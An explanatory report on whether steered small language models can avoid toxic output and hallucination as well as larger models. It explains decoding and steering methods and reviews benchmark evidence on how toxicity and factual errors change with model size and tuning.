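# Whether small language models can be steered away from toxicity and hallucination without relying on much larger models

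## What are toxicity, hallucination and decoding-time steering?

A language model is a program that uses the words so far to assign a probability to every word or word fragment (token) that could come next. A separate procedure, called decoding, turns those probabilities into sentences. The model's predictions depend on its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters, while small language models have roughly 0.1 to 4 billion and can run on a laptop or a phone.

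Language models of every size produce toxic text, which is rude, hateful or threatening, and hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported. Developers can respond by training the model further or using a larger one. They can also use decoding-time steering, which changes the model's probabilities or internal activations as it generates text, without changing its parameters. Some studies found that models with billions of parameters write more toxic text and repeat more falsehoods than smaller ones. If that holds, a small model with steering might be able to replace a large one.

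### From scores to sentences

A model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function named softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. For a token i with logit zᵢ the probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose that a model has written "The new referee is" and that its vocabulary holds only four tokens (probabilities in percent, rounded):

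| Next token | Logit | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fair | 2.0 | 49.4 | 66.4 | 38.3 | 50.6 |
| useless | 1.5 | 30.0 | 24.4 | 29.9 | 30.7 |
| late | 1.0 | 18.2 | 9.0 | 23.3 | 18.6 |
| purple | −1.0 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 8.6 | 0 |

Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. At a temperature of 1, three in ten sampled sentences would insult the referee. A lower temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token, and a higher one spreads it out. Nucleus sampling, also known as top-p, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold p. In the example, p is 90 percent and "fair" and "useless" together reach only 79.4 percent, so the set also includes "late" but excludes "purple".

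Greedy decoding always picks the most probable word, here "fair", instead of sampling. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), points out that choosing the best word at each step can miss a more probable sentence that begins with a less probable word. Deterministic methods also tend to produce repetitive text, so most open-ended generation involves some sampling.

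None of these settings changes the ranking of the tokens. Greedy decoding avoids the insult in the example only because "fair" scored highest. If "useless" had scored highest, greedy decoding would always have produced it. Changing the ranking requires information from another source, which steering supplies.

### Measuring toxicity

Researchers rarely have people rate the output for toxicity, since a single experiment can generate millions of sentences. They use an automatic classifier instead, most often Perspective API, which gives each text a score from 0 to 1. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) gives Perspective API's definition of a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The classifier was trained on comments from Wikipedia and news sites. Its score is an estimated probability, so a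 text that scores above 0.5 is rated more likely toxic than not. However, it overestimates the toxicity of harmless sentences that mention minorities.

*RealToxicityPrompts* is also the name of the most common test. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and cut each sentence in half. The first half, about twelve tokens long on average, is the prompt. The model being tested writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens each, and the classifier scores them all. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. On non-toxic prompts, OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48.

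Both numbers describe the worst of many attempts, so they can stay high even when toxic text becomes rare. In the referee example, an insult that turns up in 30 percent of single draws is almost certain to turn up at least once in 25. If steering cut its share to 4 percent, about 64 percent of sets of 25 would still contain it. More attempts also raise the scores. Gehman and colleagues found an expected maximum of 0.44 when GPT-2 wrote 25 texts without a prompt, and 0.65 when it wrote 100. Scores from different experiments are therefore comparable only when the number of continuations and the sampling settings match. The scores also do not estimate what an ordinary user would see, because the prompts deliberately over-represent toxic web text.

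Much hateful text contains no swearwords. ToxiGen addresses this with about 274,000 machine-written statements about 13 minority groups. The statements include toxic and harmless examples, and most contain no slurs. Researchers use the dataset to train classifiers and to prompt models. To check that a steered model still writes passable English, they usually also measure perplexity, which is how unlikely the model's text is under a reference model.

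### Measuring hallucination

Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define hallucination as content that is fluent and grammatical but factually wrong or without support in external evidence. They separate two failures, for which the standards of comparison differ. Factuality is agreement with the world. A model that names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia fails on factuality, and so does one that reports that a Sarah Collins travelled to Mars in 2022. Faithfulness is agreement with what the user supplied, above all a document. In one of the survey's examples the text states that plastic pollution harms marine life and disrupts ocean ecosystems; asked about the harms, the model answers that plastic disrupts recycling in cities. (The survey also counts ignored instructions and faulty reasoning as failures of faithfulness, a wider sense than most tests of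 summaries need.)

An answer can be factual but unfaithful to its source, as when a summary adds a correct date that the source doesn't contain. It can also be faithful but false, as when a summary accurately reports a mistaken article. A method that makes a model follow a document more closely therefore improves factuality only to the extent that the document is correct.

The usual tests of factuality measure different things. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of superstition or misconception, so it measures resistance to popular falsehoods more than breadth of knowledge. FACTOR gives a model a passage with one true continuation and several similar false ones, and counts how often the model assigns the true one the highest probability. This takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate text, but a model that ranks the true continuation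 highest may still write something false. For long answers, researchers split the text into short claims and check each against a reference such as Wikipedia, a procedure best known from the FActScore test. If the reference supports 16 of the 20 claims in a biography, the biography scores 80 percent. The score depends on how much the model writes, so a short, cautious biography can score higher than an informative one.

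### Why the remedies differ

To avoid a toxic word, a steering method only needs to lower its score, because a classifier can recognise the word from the text alone and the model usually gives a fair probability to a harmless alternative. A false statement looks like a true one, so to correct it the method needs a signal of which token is right, either from the model's own parameters or from outside.

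If a model asked for the capital of Saudi Arabia gives "Jeddah" a probability of 50 percent and "Riyadh" 40, it has partly learned the fact, and a modest shift in the probabilities could make "Riyadh" the top answer. If "Riyadh" has only half a percent, like a dozen other cities, lowering the probability of "Jeddah" promotes another wrong answer. The remaining options are to give the model a document that contains the answer or to have it decline to answer (abstention).

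### Where a correction can act

The most direct place is the output probabilities. The crudest version is a blocklist, which sets the probability of listed swearwords to zero. A more flexible one uses a guide, a second model or classifier whose scores shift those of the writer. Wang and colleagues give a general formula for contrasting a desirable set of logits z⁺ with an undesirable set z⁻:

P = softmax(z⁺ + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

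Here α sets the strength of the correction. Let z⁺ be the four logits from the referee example, and let z⁻ come from a model that tends to produce insults, with 1.0 for "fair", 3.0 for "useless", 1.0 for "late" and −1.0 for "purple". With α = 1, the new logits are 3.0, 0.0, 1.0 and −1.0. The probability of "useless" falls from 30.0 to 4.1 percent, and that of "fair" rises from 49.4 to 83.1 percent. The probability of "late" also falls, from 18.2 to 11.2 percent, even though its logit is unchanged, because probabilities must sum to one. The subtraction works token by token, so both sets of logits must cover the same vocabulary.

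Activation steering acts before the model computes the logits. A model passes each token through a stack of layers as a long list of numbers, called activations. A researcher can record these for two groups of text, say polite and insulting, and subtract one group's average from the other's to get a direction v. While the model writes, the method replaces the activations h at a chosen layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the change. Wang and colleagues note that this approach assumes the model already encodes the information needed for the target output. That is plausible for politeness but may be false for a particular fact, and smaller models are likely to lack more facts. Activation methods can also compute a new correction at every step, as PPLM does using a toxicity classifier, but in tests by Gehman and colleagues this took 14 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2.

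Finally, steering can happen after the drafts are finished. The model writes several complete answers, a scorer ranks them, and the user sees only the best. If each draft independently has a 30 percent chance of being toxic, four drafts will all be toxic less than 1 percent of the time, so a reliable classifier would nearly always have a clean one to pick. Generating four drafts takes about four times as much computation as generating one. The method helps less with factual errors, because a model that lacks a fact tends to get it wrong in every draft, and even when one draft is right, the scorer has to recognise it.

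### What counts as small

In 2020 the standard test model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in sizes from 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3, with 175 billion, was over a thousand times larger than the smallest version. Much of the early evidence on steering comes from the GPT-2 family, which were base models trained only to continue text.

Since then, small models' capabilities have changed more than their parameter counts. *Less Is More* (Oliveira, 2026) puts the usual limit at 3 billion parameters; a limit of 4 billion would also include models such as Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 series includes versions with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters, and each comes as both a base model and one tuned to follow instructions, according to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk is stunned by Alibaba’s new Qwen 3.5*. Google's Gemma 4 has two phone-sized variants, E2B and E4B, where the E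 stands for "effective" parameters, those active while the model runs. *Google unveils Gemma 4 open models that can run on smartphones, PC* (Shrivastava) lists Android phones and Raspberry Pi computers among their targets, and *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* (Bonggolto, 2026) describes a version of E2B built for the chip in Google's Pixel phones.

Olmicro may be the most convenient recent family for research. It consists of five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, which the research institute Ai2 released in November 2026 together with their training data. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* reports an average of 56.5 for the largest model on a suite of question-answering, reading, mathematics and coding tests, against 27.4 for the smallest, so a tenfold difference in size matters a good deal even among small models. The largest model of Pythia, a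 comparable family from 2023, scores around chance on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge. A result on GPT-2 may not carry over to a 2026 model of the same size.

The term "small language model" now also covers larger models. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) applies it to a system with 30 billion parameters because the system runs on a single consumer graphics card. Running on a phone no longer reliably indicates that a model is small, either. The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model* describes a 27-billion-parameter model that PrismML compressed to 3.9 gigabytes for an iPhone. Both models have many times as many parameters as Gemma 4 E2B, regardless of file size.

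### Four ways of relying on a larger model

A much larger model can write the text in place of the small one. PrismML proposes doing this only for the hardest steps, which would go to a large model in the cloud, while simple or private tasks stay on the device. This saves money on easy requests, but the difficult ones, where hallucination is presumably most likely, still depend on the large model.

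A larger model can also guide each token through a formula like the one above, but it has to run at every step, which removes most of the computation saved by using a small model. The formula doesn't require a large guide, and one no bigger than the model it guides avoids this problem.

A small model can also rely on a larger one only during training. In distillation, a small model trains on the outputs of a larger "teacher", as Muse Glimmer did, and no longer needs the teacher afterwards. Whether such a model counts as independent depends on the purpose. The teacher does not matter to a hospital that wants to keep data on its own machines, but a laboratory without access to a large model cannot repeat the training. The same ambiguity affects steering experiments, because a method that needs no large model may be correcting a small model that got its abilities from one.

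Finally, a larger model can check the result, either once the answer is finished or during generation, as in speculative decoding. As Wang and colleagues describe it, an efficient drafting step proposes several tokens, and the large model verifies them in parallel and keeps only those that meet its criteria. When a small model drafts the tokens, the large model runs faster but is still needed.

### What substitution would require

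A steered small model can replace a larger one if it behaves as well, is equally useful and costs less in total. A comparison of their behaviour must measure toxicity and hallucination separately, using the same prompts and sampling settings for both models. It should use the larger model as people would deploy it, with its own safety training, because a raw base model from the same family is easier to match.

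Steered models must also be judged on usefulness, because a model that never answers produces nothing toxic or false. Suppose a steered small model answers 40 of 100 questions and gets 4 wrong, while a large one answers 90 and gets 9 wrong. Both err in 10 percent of their answers, but the small model gives the user 36 correct answers and the large one gives 81. Some losses of usefulness do not appear in tests of toxicity or truth. Oliveira tried to get small models on Android phones to create complete puzzles for a word game, each with a word, a category, a difficulty rating and five hints. The models broke the required format and miscounted letters. After five days of work, the finished game took its words from a curated list and used the model only to write three short hints, with a prepared fallback for when it failed.

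A steered model's total resource use includes running the small model, training the guide, holding the guide in memory, and any extra drafts or calls to a checker. A 2-billion-parameter model that needs two guides of equal size runs three models for every token, so it may be fairer to compare it with a single 6-billion-parameter model that needs no steering.

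## Do larger models write more toxic text?

Larger base models tend to write more toxic text than small ones when the prompt is toxic. The evidence conflicts for harmless prompts. When DeepMind sampled from its Gopher models without a prompt, toxicity did not rise with size. Training data can matter more than size. Safety training, or even a set of polite example conversations placed before the prompt, flattens the rise in toxicity with size and sometimes reverses it. In the form people normally use, small models are therefore not clearly less toxic than large ones.

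### Experiments that found a rise

The clearest rise in toxicity appears in seven models that the AI company Anthropic trained on the same mixture of web pages, books and code. They range from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times the size of the one before. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) gave every model 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, half of them toxic, and sampled the usual 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. They scored the text with Detoxify, an open-source classifier that was easier for them to use than Perspective API. The two classifiers' scores for the prompts had a correlation of 0.83. Average toxicity rose steadily with model size after both toxic and non-toxic prompts.

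The usual measures, expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability, gave a less clear result. Both varied widely between prompts, and neither changed smoothly with size. This may be partly because the worst of 25 continuations is often toxic even for a small model, which leaves little room for the scores to rise. The average is more sensitive here. Most continuations score close to 0 and a smaller group scores high, with few in between. As models grow, more continuations fall in the high group, so the average rises because plainly toxic text becomes more common, not because every continuation becomes slightly more toxic.

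Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, put the same trend into a regression:

toxicity score = β(size) + γ · (1 if the prompt is toxic, otherwise 0) + error

Each model size has its own β, and γ is the average effect of a toxic prompt. The β estimates rise smoothly with size. The models, prompt collection and classifier are those of Askell and colleagues, so this is not independent evidence. Every model received the same prompts, half of them toxic, so the differences between the β values are differences in average score. The regression adds confidence intervals, but with a single β per size it cannot show whether the rise is steeper after toxic prompts. Ganguli and colleagues caution that they do not know how noticeable the increase would be to a human reader.

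OpenAI's GPT-3 models ranked in a similar order on a much smaller test. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) wrote 40 questions on eight sensitive topics to target the models' weaknesses. Models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters answered each question three times, and the researchers averaged the answers' Perspective API scores for toxicity, severe toxicity, threat and insult. The largest base model had the highest mean. With 120 answers per model, the test is too small to rank neighbouring sizes with much confidence, and because the questions were chosen to provoke bad answers, the results are weak evidence of how the models answer ordinary questions.

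### Matching a toxic prompt and producing toxicity unprompted

All of these experiments prompted the models. A model can score badly on them because it tends to write toxic text in general, or because it is good at continuing whatever it is given. DeepMind's tests of its Gopher family help separate these explanations. The family's six models range from 44 million to 280 billion parameters, and all were trained on DeepMind's MassiveText corpus. DeepMind took about 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, generated 25 continuations of each, this time up to 100 tokens long, and scored the continuations with Perspective API. It also sampled 25,000 texts from each model with no prompt.

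After toxic prompts, the larger models' continuations were more toxic on average, up to about 7.1 billion parameters, where the increase levelled off. Even then the continuations were almost always less toxic than the prompts. Without a prompt, average toxicity was low at every size, slightly below that of the training data, and did not grow. The toxicity probabilities are as follows, together with those of two other models that DeepMind tested in the same way:

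| Model | Training data | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | MassiveText | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| 117 million | MassiveText | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| 417 million | MassiveText | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| 1.4 billion | MassiveText | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| 7.1 billion | MassiveText | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.87 |
| 280 billion (Gopher) | MassiveText | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
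| 1.4 billion | C4 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.87 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | WebText | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.92 |

On this measure, the 280-billion-parameter model is slightly less toxic than the 1.4-billion one in all three columns. After non-toxic prompts, it has almost the same toxicity as the 44-million one. The rise that DeepMind found on toxic prompts is mainly a rise in the average score, as in Anthropic's models.

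One explanation is how base models learn. They are trained to predict how a text continues, and toxic openings tend to have toxic continuations. Suppose 5 percent of the openings in a corpus are toxic, and toxic text follows 40 percent of the toxic openings but only 2.1 percent of the harmless ones. Overall, about 4 percent of continuations are toxic. A model too weak to use the opening would produce toxic text 4 percent of the time after any prompt. A perfect predictor would produce it 40 percent of the time after a toxic opening and 2.1 percent of the time after a harmless one. Without a prompt, both models would produce it 4 percent of the time. Better prediction can therefore make a model look more toxic on a test full of toxic prompts even though its overall rate of toxic output has not changed.

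This account fits Gopher's results both after toxic prompts and without prompts. It also fits a separate test in which the same models classified online comments as toxic or harmless after seeing a few examples. The smaller models did no better than guessing. With 20 examples, the largest model ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one about 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A model that recognises toxicity better can better identify the kind of text it is continuing.

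Better prediction does not explain as well the rise in toxicity that Askell and colleagues found after non-toxic prompts, since it should lower toxicity there. Part of the rise may come from how the test was built. Gehman and colleagues selected whole sentences by toxicity before halving them, so a prompt with a low score can be the opening of a toxic sentence, and a larger model may be better at predicting the toxic ending. However, no experiment described here separates such prompts from the openings of harmless sentences, so unprovoked toxicity may really increase with model size.

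### The effect of training data

The models in the last two rows of the table are nearly the same size but were trained on different text. One was trained on C4, a large web corpus that excludes pages containing listed swearwords, and the other, GPT-2, was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to. Without a prompt, the C4 model's toxicity probability is 0.12 and GPT-2's is 0.42. Across the Gopher family, whose largest model is more than 6,000 times the size of its smallest, the probability ranges only from 0.13 to 0.20. The choice of corpus made a much larger difference than size did, at least for unprompted text. After toxic prompts, all eight models score between 0.85 and 0.92, a range too narrow to show much effect of either corpus or size.

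This makes comparisons across families nearly useless for measuring the effect of size. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested 62 models on prompts taken from web documents in 17 languages. The prompts averaged about 400 tokens, longer than those in RealToxicityPrompts. Each model wrote ten continuations of up to 512 tokens, which were scored with Perspective API. Among the base models, the correlation between parameter count and toxicity was 0.015. It was statistically significant because the number of texts was large, but it accounts for about 0.02 percent of the variation in scores.

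Jain and colleagues then tested Pythia, a family of models that range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters but share the same training data and other settings. On 5,000 English prompts, average toxicity rose with size and levelled off near 2.8 billion parameters. The models with more than a billion parameters scored at least 0.3 standard deviations above the smallest one. If scores followed a normal distribution, a gap of 0.3 would make a random text from the larger model more toxic than one from the smallest about 58 percent of the time. The gap between the 2.8- and 12-billion-parameter models was no more than 0.1 standard deviations. Jain and colleagues note that Meta also reported more toxicity at larger sizes for LLaMA and Llama 2, while Gehman and colleagues, and a 2022 DeepMind study, found that larger models were not necessarily more toxic.

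They suggest that toxic language is among the rarer patterns in a corpus, which a model can reproduce only once it has enough parameters, much as larger models memorise more of their training text. Another possible explanation is that small models write too little, or too badly, to produce toxic text. A toxicity score alone cannot separate these models from ones that avoid toxic language. In languages with plentiful training data, the average toxicity of Bloomz, a multilingual family tuned to follow instructions, rose from 0.142 for the model with 560 million parameters to 0.173 at 3 billion and 0.182 at 7.1 billion. But the smallest model's texts averaged 96 characters, against 524 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Jain and colleagues suspect that short, poor completions explain its low score. The same could be true of the smallest Pythia and Gopher models.

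Replacing a large model with a smaller one does little to reduce toxicity unless the smaller one is below the size at which toxicity levels off. In Pythia, nearly all of the rise occurs among small language models, and in Gopher it ends at 7.1 billion parameters. A 3-billion-parameter model would then be almost as toxic as a 12-billion one from the same family, and only models with a few hundred million parameters or fewer would be noticeably less toxic. Anthropic's models are the exception. Their average toxicity kept rising up to 52 billion parameters, which could be due to their different training data or the different classifier used.

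### What instructions and tuning change

Base models are rarely what people use, and a little guidance is enough to alter the trend. Askell and colleagues placed 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in front of each request. In every conversation an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. They also tried context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if these conversations were present, so that they no longer take up space in the input. The training minimises

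L(θ) = KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

where p₀ is the original model, C the conversations, X ordinary text and p_θ the model in training. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical.

After non-toxic prompts, both methods lowered average toxicity considerably and by similar amounts. After toxic prompts, the reduction grew with model size and became large only at around 12 billion parameters. With the conversations in place, toxicity tended to fall as models grew, the opposite of the trend without them. After toxic prompts, the conversations even raised smaller models' expected maximum toxicity, a measure of their worst continuations.

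The conversations do not account for all of these reductions, because the prompted and distilled models were also explicitly asked for a non-toxic completion, while the plain models were not. The models also tended to continue the dialogue with thanks from an imaginary user. Askell and colleagues blocked this friendly text because it lowered the toxicity scores by more than the methods themselves did.

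Other model families behaved similarly. DeepMind gave its models a prompt that described a respectful, polite and inclusive assistant, and rewrote the toxic prompts as questions from a user. From 117 million parameters upwards, toxicity then tended to fall slightly with size, except on the most toxic questions. Solaiman and Dennison trained the GPT-3 models further on 80 short texts that reflected a chosen set of values. The 175-billion-parameter model had been the most toxic before this training and became the least toxic. Training on a control set of ordinary passages from books and Wikipedia also reduced toxicity, but by less. The ability that makes a large model continue an insult in kind apparently also lets it follow a polite example, so base models' toxicity on toxic prompts is easier to correct at large sizes.

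Jain and colleagues found no consistent effect of size on toxicity in two families of models that developers had already tuned, Llama 2-Chat and Tülu 2, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Llama 2-Chat's toxicity fell and then rose with size, while Tülu 2's rose and then fell. The 70-billion-parameter models differed from smaller ones in the same family by less than 0.15 standard deviations. Tuning had a larger effect, with base models scoring about 0.4 standard deviations higher in toxicity than tuned ones. The toxicity of the continuation was also less correlated with that of the prompt in tuned models (0.44 to 0.49) than in base models (0.65).

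Large models are therefore more toxic mainly when large base models are compared with very small ones, and that comparison matters little in practice. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat had an average toxicity of 0.088, the second lowest of all 62 models, while the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia base model had the highest, 0.328. A small steered model meant to replace a large chat model has to match the 0.088, and the slight advantage of very small base models over large ones does not help much with that.

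These measurements date from 2021 to 2024 and were made on models older than Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, which differ from Pythia and GPT-3 in training data and tuning. The best evidence on size comes from the Anthropic, Gopher and Pythia experiments, which each used a thousand or more prompts to compare base models of many sizes trained on the same data. Ai2's Olmicro family could extend these experiments if all its models share one training corpus, because their sizes fall in the range where Pythia's toxicity was still rising.

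## Do larger models hallucinate more?

Larger models usually state fewer falsehoods than small ones because they have learned more facts, but they are not reliably better at declining to answer when they don't know. The best-known evidence that size makes models less truthful comes from TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, and it applies mainly to base models from around 2021. More recent results that seem to favour small models use measures that leave out how much a model gets right.

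### Popular misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses questions on subjects including health, law and conspiracy theories to provoke imitative falsehoods, which are false statements so common in the training text that base models tend to repeat them. Models that predict text better should make these errors more often, even though they should make fewer errors in multiplication. The models answered with greedy decoding, and the researchers judged every answer by hand.

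An answer counts as true if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" and correct but irrelevant remarks both count as true. Lin and colleagues therefore also recorded whether each answer was informative. The largest member of GPT-Neo/J, an open family of base models, was 17 percentage points less truthful than the smallest. Lin and colleagues describe the smallest as 60 times smaller, but the parameter counts give a ratio of 48. The results for this family and for GPT-3 are below, in percent, with the last column calculated from the two before it.

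| Model | True | Informative | True and informative | Informative answers that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo/J, 125 million | 43.6 | 54.3 | 10.3 | 19 |
| GPT-Neo/J, 1.3 billion | 37.9 | 74.5 | 16.2 | 22 |
| GPT-Neo/J, 2.7 billion | 40.0 | 78.9 | 21.9 | 28 |
| GPT-Neo/J, 6 billion | 26.8 | 90.0 | 18.2 | 20 |
| GPT-3, 350 million | 37.0 | 72.7 | 14.2 | 20 |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 31.9 | 86.3 | 19.3 | 22 |
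| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 23.6 | 95.5 | 19.3 | 20 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 | 19 |

Truthfulness falls with size in both families, but the share of informative answers that are true stays near 20 percent, apart from one higher value at 2.7 billion parameters. Larger models mainly give fewer answers that are true but uninformative. In GPT-Neo/J, these fell from 33 percent of all answers to 9 percent, while answers that were both true and informative rose from 10 to 18 percent. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The small model's answer scores better, but probably not because it had learned that the superstition is false.

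Part of GPT-3's decline comes from how the questions were chosen. Lin and colleagues tried their first batch on the 175-billion-parameter model and discarded the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without this filter. On the unfiltered questions, the decline was smaller but still present. The largest GPT-3 had an average truth score of 0.28 out of 1, slightly above the 6.7-billion model's 0.26 but below the 350-million model's 0.38. GPT-Neo/J, which was not used in the filtering, declined in a similar way.

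The decline is also specific to misconceptions. When Lin and colleagues turned some of the questions into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words, the larger models in every family gave more true answers. So size already helped with plain factual questions in 2021.

### Later and tuned models

Tuning reversed the trend, much as it did for toxicity. Anthropic's plain models became less truthful with size, but the versions it tuned with its polite example conversations improved again at the largest sizes. So did InstructGPT, which OpenAI had tuned on human preferences, and DeepMind's Gopher, a base model trained on more heavily filtered text. These results come from a multiple-choice version of the test, which measures how much probability a model gives to the true answers compared with the false ones.

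Scores improved slowly with model size. Lin and colleagues extended InstructGPT's trend in a straight line and found that a model with 10²⁰ parameters would score 48 percent, compared with 95 percent for a person. They expected real progress to be faster and warned that three data points per family were too few for strong conclusions.

Instructions that encouraged the largest GPT-3 to be truthful raised its share of true answers from 20 to 58 percent. Most of the additional true answers were uninformative, and the share that were both true and informative rose only from 18 to 21 percent. TruthfulQA is also weak evidence about models released in 2026, since its questions and reference answers have been public for years and may be in those models' training data.

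### Three measures of hallucination

Studies measure hallucination in different ways, and a model can improve on one measure while getting worse on another. TruthfulQA measures the error share, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions. The guessing rate is the share of questions that a model answers wrongly instead of declining, out of those it doesn't answer correctly. The within-answer rise is the increase in false claims between the start and the end of a long answer.

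Suppose that a small and a large model each receive 100 questions and then write some long answers, with these invented results:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 20 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 24 |
| Questions declined | 50 | 6 |
| Error share | 30% | 24% |
| Guessing rate | 37.5% (30 of 80) | 80% (24 of 30) |
| False claims at the start of a long answer | 40% | 10% |
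| False claims at the end | 50% | 20% |
| Within-answer rise, relative to the start | 25% | 100% |

The large model gives fewer wrong answers and more than three times as many correct ones. But its guessing rate is twice as high, because it declines only 6 of the 30 questions it can't answer. In the long answers, the share of false claims rises by 10 percentage points for both models. The relative rise is four times as large for the large model only because its share of false claims was lower to begin with.

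The error share is a measure of how often a user should expect a wrong answer. The guessing rate matters more when a search tool or a person can take over the questions that the model declines. The within-answer rise is useful for deciding how long an answer to request, but comparing the accuracy of two models also requires knowing their starting levels.

### Guessing instead of declining

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, measured the guessing rate with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from law and medicine to software. An AI system wrote the questions from authoritative sources so that each had one short, exact answer. The models had no search tools, and their instructions stated that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. Another model then graded every reply as correct, partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). Jackson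 and colleagues define

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

This formula does not include correct answers, so a model could answer twice as many questions correctly and keep the same hallucination rate if it still guessed on the same proportion of the rest.

Jackson and colleagues compared open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, of different sizes. Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, clearly increased with the number of parameters, but the hallucination rate did not consistently fall. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the test, also suggested that the high accuracy of xAI's Grok 4 might be partly due to its reported three trillion parameters.

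Among closed models, a more accurate model can also give more wrong answers. With its reasoning set to high, OpenAI's GPT-5 shared the top accuracy of 39 percent but had a hallucination rate of 81 percent, so it answered about half of all the questions wrongly. Anthropic's cheaper Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16 percent and a hallucination rate of 26 percent, so it answered about 22 percent of the questions wrongly.

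As of early September 2026, the models with the lowest hallucination rates on the results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* were MiniCPM5-1B, at 1 percent, and G9v3-3B, at 12 percent. Their names suggest that they have only one and three billion parameters. A rate of 1 percent means at most about 60 wrong answers to the 6,000 questions, which a model can achieve by declining to answer almost all of them. The result therefore shows that a very small model can avoid guessing, but not that it can give useful answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67 percent.

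Other models show that size does not determine caution. The Decoder reported that at the test's launch, the smallest version of OpenAI's gpt-oss, with about 20 billion parameters, did badly on both accuracy and reliability. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, with less than half as many parameters, did better than several models of similar or larger size on the Omniscience Index, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A weakness of the index is that a model declining every question would have scored 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models tested.

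The hallucination rate is also an imperfect way to compare models of different sizes, because each model's rate covers only the questions it failed. A small model fails many questions that a larger one can answer, while the larger model's failures are mostly the hardest questions in the set. A fairer test of caution would compare the two on questions that neither can answer.

### Errors in long answers

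A more direct challenge to large models comes from Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, a single-author preprint from July that measures the within-answer rise. Chakrabarti had models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family write long answers on 401 topics from a collection called LongFact++. Anthropic's Claude split the answers into claims and searched the web for evidence on each. Chakrabarti then fitted a regression to the results:

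log-odds(claim is supported) = β₀ + β₁ · position + u

Position runs from 0 at the start of an answer to 1 at the end, and u is a separate adjustment for each answer, because some topics are harder than others. The fit gives the share of unsupported claims at the start, p(0), and at the end, p(1). The preprint reports the relative rise between them, (p(1) − p(0)) / p(0). Multiplying that rise by the starting share gives the columns for percentage points and for the end of the answer in this table:

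| Model | Unsupported at start | Relative rise | Rise in percentage points | Unsupported at end | Supported claims, whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.0% | 13.9% | 9 | 72% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.3% | 48.5% | 19 | 57% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5% | 86.6% | 23 | 49% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.2% | 96.6% | 20 | 42% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.7% | 82.1% | 15 | 34% | 68.7% |
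| Qwen3-32B | 11.1% | 152.8% | 17 | 28% | 75.2% |

The relative rise in unsupported claims from the start of an answer to the end is 11 times as large for the 32-billion-parameter model as for the 0.6-billion one. But the large model still makes unsupported claims only 28 percent of the time at the end of its answers, less than half as often as the small one does at the start. The paper's title is accurate only if reliability means that a model's rate of unsupported claims stays close to its starting level. If reliability means the chance that a claim is true, it increases with model size at every step in the table, both at the end of an answer and on average.

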